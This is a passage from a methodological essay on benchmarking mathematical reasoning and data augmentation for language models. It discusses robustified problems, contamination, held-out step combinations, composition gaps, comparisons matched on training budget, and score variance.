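Altered benchmarks often mix changes in wording with changes in structure. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) "robustified" 400 olympiad problems for IMO-Bench by rewording them, changing numbers, adding irrelevant details or restating them in an equivalent form. Five models scored 1.8 to 3.5 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. The paper's text mentions an 11.2-point gap for one model, but the largest drop in its detailed results is 7.6 points, for a single subject.

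One of the originals asks for the maximum of x + y + z, where the variables are positive and 16xyz = (x + y)²(x + z)². The altered version replaces x, y and z with a + b − c, b + c − a and c + a − b, where a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, and also changes a constant. The answer rises from 4 to 8, and a solver who knows the original method has to undo the substitution before using it. In another problem, the altered version replaces the variable n with a specific number and adds an irrelevant set of integers and an irrelevant function. An average score over both kinds of change can't show whether a model has trouble with new wording or with an extra step.

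Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, treat different kinds of change to a problem separately. They organized a contest to predict which problems a system will still answer correctly after the problems are changed, using symbolic templates for olympiad problems, half of them unpublished. In an entry to this contest, *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) examined which changes did the most damage. Across eight systems and only seven problems, the most damaging change was an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem in 43% of cases, and a surface change in at most 10%.

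In the James problem, such a premise could be that the five 4-pound packs weigh 25 pounds in total. The correct response is to point out the contradiction. Ishraq and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems with similar contradictions. The model pointed out the contradiction in none of 274 attempts and gave the original answer in 44% of them. Paraphrase training could make this worse, because it teaches a model to ignore differences in wording.

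A model can also fail a reworded question by chance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 groups of four simple questions, each with a new original and three variants. More than half include an image. The originals and variants were about equally hard, which suggests that rewriting a question does not by itself lower scores.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but 92.4% when it had to answer all four versions of a question correctly on four attempts each. Across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall on this stricter measure came from questions a model always failed, and half from questions it answered correctly only some of the time. A single failure on a paraphrase is therefore weak evidence of memorization, so researchers need to test both the original and the paraphrase several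 times.

Researchers also have to choose the original questions and the variants in the same way. Kelly and colleagues kept a question, original or variant, only if at least one model in a small panel had failed it. If they had filtered only the variants, the variants would have seemed harder even if rewording made no difference.

A reworded test favours models trained on paraphrases, and a test with new numbers favours models trained on problems with varied numbers. A small drop in score between the original and altered tests can mean that training covered the altered forms, or that the model does badly on both tests. If the programs that generate a test also supply training data, Cheng and colleagues recommend holding out either new versions or whole families of problems. Only a held-out family tests a new computation, because new versions of a training family require one that the model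 has already practised.

Newly written problems avoid some of these difficulties. Luong and colleagues tested models on written proofs, and Grok 4 Heavy scored 76.2% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and 11.1% on 18 new problems. The two sets may differ in difficulty, and three of the new problems counted as zero because the model returned no response. GPT-5 scored 19.0% and 15.9% on the same two sets, respectively.

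Exposure can also be easy to check directly. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) excludes 53 of 135 recent AIME problems because they overlap with DAPO, a training set for reinforcement learning. Answer length can be another clue. In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model correctly answered two AIME 2025 problems in about 10 tokens each, too few for any reasoning. On the problems at the same positions in the 2026 contest, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. This suggests recall but does not prove it, because the problems were different.

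### New combinations of familiar steps

A structural split holds out combinations of steps instead of wordings. Template splits do this for database queries, and OMEGA does something similar for pairs of mathematical skills. For word problems, someone first has to label the steps in each solution. A small split around James's question could look like this.

| Set | Problem | Steps |
|---|---|---|
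| Training | Five 4-pound packs go into an empty freezer that holds 50 pounds. How much room is left? (30 pounds) | total weight, then subtraction |
| Training | A 12-pound roast loses 2 pounds in trimming. What does the rest cost at $5.50 a pound? ($55) | subtraction, then bill from weight |
| Test, familiar combination | Six 3-pound packs go into an empty freezer that holds 40 pounds. How much room is left? (22 pounds) | total weight, then subtraction |
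| Test, new combination | James's question ($110) | total weight, then bill from weight |

Training includes each of James's steps as part of a longer solution, but never the two together. A model that has learned to combine them should do nearly as well on the last row as on the row above it. A model that solves only the familiar combination has probably learned whole procedures.

The split fails if the training set also contains problems that use the price of a pack. A model could then work out that a pack costs $22 and multiply by five, without using the combination the test is meant to hold out. The designer has to rule out every equivalent solution method or record which one the model uses.

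Augmentation also has to come after the split, and every new example needs a check for the held-out combination. A resampled solution could take a different route and introduce that combination into the training set. A backward question about James would contain both steps of the combination, so it belongs in the test set.

A simpler test is to hold out solutions of a certain length. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, wrote questions that combine historical dates, such as ranking four events from earliest to latest. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on questions that combine certain numbers of facts and tested it on questions that combine other numbers. The table shows how often the model failed a question after showing that it knew the necessary facts and could answer each sub-question.

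| Facts per training question | Failures with 4 facts | With 6 facts | With 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 or 4 | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4 or 6, with longer training | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| 2, 4, 6 or 8, with longer training | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

Failures dropped sharply on questions of the lengths used in training but much less on longer ones. Testing only the trained lengths would have greatly overstated the model's ability to combine facts. The estimates are rough because few eight-fact questions passed the checks on facts and sub-questions. For another run, the paper gives the failure rate on four-fact questions as 24.1% in one place and 30.8% in another.

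This result looks worse than the one for Atom-Task, where training on three-step chains was often enough for nine-step chains. One likely reason is that Yu, Xing and colleagues asked the model to reason in at most four sentences, while the Atom-Task solutions wrote out every step.

Structural splits favour augmentation that uses the same list of steps as the test. If one language model both writes the subproblems and labels the steps in the test, a model trained on those subproblems has practised exactly the steps labelled in the test. Independent labelling by a second person or model would reduce this advantage. A split by length favours training on long, composed problems. Neither split favours paraphrases, so if training on them improved results on new combinations of steps, that would be strong evidence that they help a model reuse steps.

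### Testing the parts and the whole

Two models can fail James's question for different reasons. One cannot find the total weight, and the other finds it when asked but never uses it in the full problem. Paired tests distinguish these cases by scoring the subproblems and the full problem separately.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, built such a test from 354 competition-style problems. For each problem, GPT-5.4 used the reference solution to write a "roadmap" of intermediate questions. Six models attempted each intermediate question on its own. They also attempted the full problem with no help, with the roadmap, and with both the roadmap and its answers. Each model had eight attempts in each case, and at least one correct answer counted as a success.

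On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, it solved every intermediate question it was given but never solved the full problem, even with all the intermediate answers. After removing the cases that a language model judged to be grading errors, 24% to 37% of the problems remained.

Wang, Ma and colleagues call this the composition gap, but their test overestimates how often models fail to combine steps they know. They selected problems on which one model had done better on the parts than on the whole. They also did not test the final step separately, because its answer is essentially the answer to the problem, so a model can pass every test of the parts without being able to do the last step.

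A closer check found few clear cases of failed composition. The researchers had labelled 18 problems as real failures of composition in one model. When they gave a similar model the intermediate answers, it solved 16 of the 18 at least once. Five of the 18 had faulty reference answers. In one clear case, though, the second model answered both intermediate questions correctly in all eight attempts, then failed the full problem eight times when given both answers.

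How strictly we test whether a model knows the parts also matters. Suppose a model answers each of two subproblems correctly one time in eight. It passes a test that requires one success, but it will get both right in the same attempt only about once in 64. It will usually fail all eight attempts at the whole problem, even if combining the answers is trivial. Yu, Xing and colleagues therefore required consistent answers to several wordings of each fact. This rule removed 15% to 44% of the questions that had passed a check of the sub-questions alone.

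Some of the remaining gap came from limits on how much the models could write. When Yu, Xing and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason at length, its failure rate on questions with known parts fell from 57–92% to 19–29%. A fair paired test should give the model enough room to write out how it combines the parts.

Testing models on the parts of problems favours those trained on subproblems, because they have practised questions of the same form. But the composition gap, the share of problems a model fails among those whose parts it knows, can make the same models look worse. Suppose one model knows all the parts of 40 problems out of 100 and solves 30 of those, a gap of 25%. Another, trained on subproblems, knows all the parts of 70 and solves 42 of those, a gap of 40%. The second model solves more problems but has the larger gap. A paper should report for how many problems the model knows all the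 parts, how many of those it solves, and its overall accuracy.

### What a fair comparison keeps equal

Wang, Ma and colleagues also trained two models from the same starting point, one with rewards only for final answers and one with extra rewards for intermediate questions. The starting model solved 76 of the 354 problems without help. After training, the model rewarded only for final answers solved 106, and the other solved 96. The lower score isn't clear evidence against subproblems, because the second run made half as many attempts per training step and also began with SFT on worked solutions. The researchers say the comparison can't show which method is better.

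Two methods that use the same problems can still differ in the amount of training, depending on what one counts. Suppose a set has 1,000 problems, each with a 600-token solution. A paraphrase keeps the full solution, while each of four subproblems needs only a quarter of it, or 150 tokens. Suppose also that in RLVR the model makes eight attempts at every item and gets one reward per attempt.

| Training set | Items | Solution tokens for SFT | Rewards in RLVR |
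|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 1,000 | 600,000 | 8,000 |
| With one paraphrase each | 2,000 | 1,200,000 | 16,000 |
| With four paraphrases each | 5,000 | 3,000,000 | 40,000 |
| With four subproblems each | 5,000 | 1,200,000 | 40,000 |

If paraphrasing and adding subproblems each contribute four items per problem, the set with paraphrases has 2.5 times as many tokens. If the researchers match tokens instead, the set with subproblems has 2.5 times as many items. A careful study would therefore report both comparisons. For reinforcement learning, it should also count the tokens the model generates, since attempts at subproblems are usually shorter than attempts at full problems.

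The same number of rewards can provide very different amounts of information. If the model solves the originals and their paraphrases 1% of the time, about 390 of the 5,000 groups of attempts will contain both successes and failures. If subproblems replace the paraphrases and the model solves them half the time, about 4,050 groups will. The comparison should keep this difference, because it is the main reason to use subproblems in GRPO.

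Every method should use the same source problems, or one method may gain access to new steps. One teacher model should write all the added examples, with the same budget for writing and checking them. That budget has to include rejected examples. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, allowed up to 20 proposals for each problem they converted into a program.

Access to reference solutions is harder to equalize, because subproblems usually come from them and paraphrases do not need them. One option is to give every model SFT on the same reference solutions before applying the different methods, which tests whether splitting a known solution into subproblems adds anything to training on it. Another is to withhold the solutions from all methods, which tests whether the teacher can find useful subproblems without them.

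Using the same data doesn't guarantee equal training either. Yu, Xing and colleagues compared GRPO with SFT on the same questions with two or four facts. On the four-fact questions, the failure rate was 24.5% after GRPO, 76.9% after SFT on reasoning and answers, and 69.8% with no training. But GRPO also trained on eight new attempts at each question, so some of its advantage could come from those extra attempts.

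### How much scores vary by chance

Many of the gains reported for augmentation are only a few points on a contest with 30 problems. For AIME 2024, Liu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.8 points when they average 16 runs and 0.7 when they average 64. Four times as many runs should halve the deviation to 0.9, which is about what they found.

The uncertainty is larger when comparing two models, because both scores vary. Multiplying the standard error by √2 gives about 2.5 points with 16 runs and 1.0 with 64, so a 95% interval for the difference is roughly ±5 and ±2 points, respectively. A 3-point gain would be within the range of chance with 16 runs but not with 64.

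Attempting each problem more times doesn't remove the uncertainty from having so few problems. Suppose one model's advantage over another varies between problems with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 30 problems, the average advantage is uncertain by about 1.96 × 20/√30, or 7 points either way, however often the models attempt them. Reducing this to 2 points would take nearly 400 problems. Sheikh, who tested 59 AIME problems with four attempts each, estimates an interval of about ±13 to 16 points and treats those results only as descriptive.

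Rewording can make a test look larger than it is, because a model's results on versions of the same problem are correlated. If each problem has m versions and the correlation between their results is ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) unrelated ones. For the twelve best models in Humanity's First Exam, ρ was between 0.09 and 0.20, so its 544 questions are equivalent to about 340 to 430 unrelated ones. Kelly and colleagues account for this in most of their intervals by resampling whole groups of four versions.

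Results also vary between training runs, which use different random samples and orders of data. Testing one model repeatedly cannot show how much of its gain came from a lucky training run. Measuring this requires training several models on each kind of data, which most of the augmentation studies did not do.

Trying many methods and reporting the best adds another source of error. In Ishraq and colleagues' contest entry, the method that looked strongest on the data they already had got 4 of 14 hidden cases right, while a simpler method that had failed their earlier test got 10 right. Researchers who compare many mixtures of paraphrases and subproblems can avoid this error by choosing a mixture using one set of problems and measuring its performance on another.
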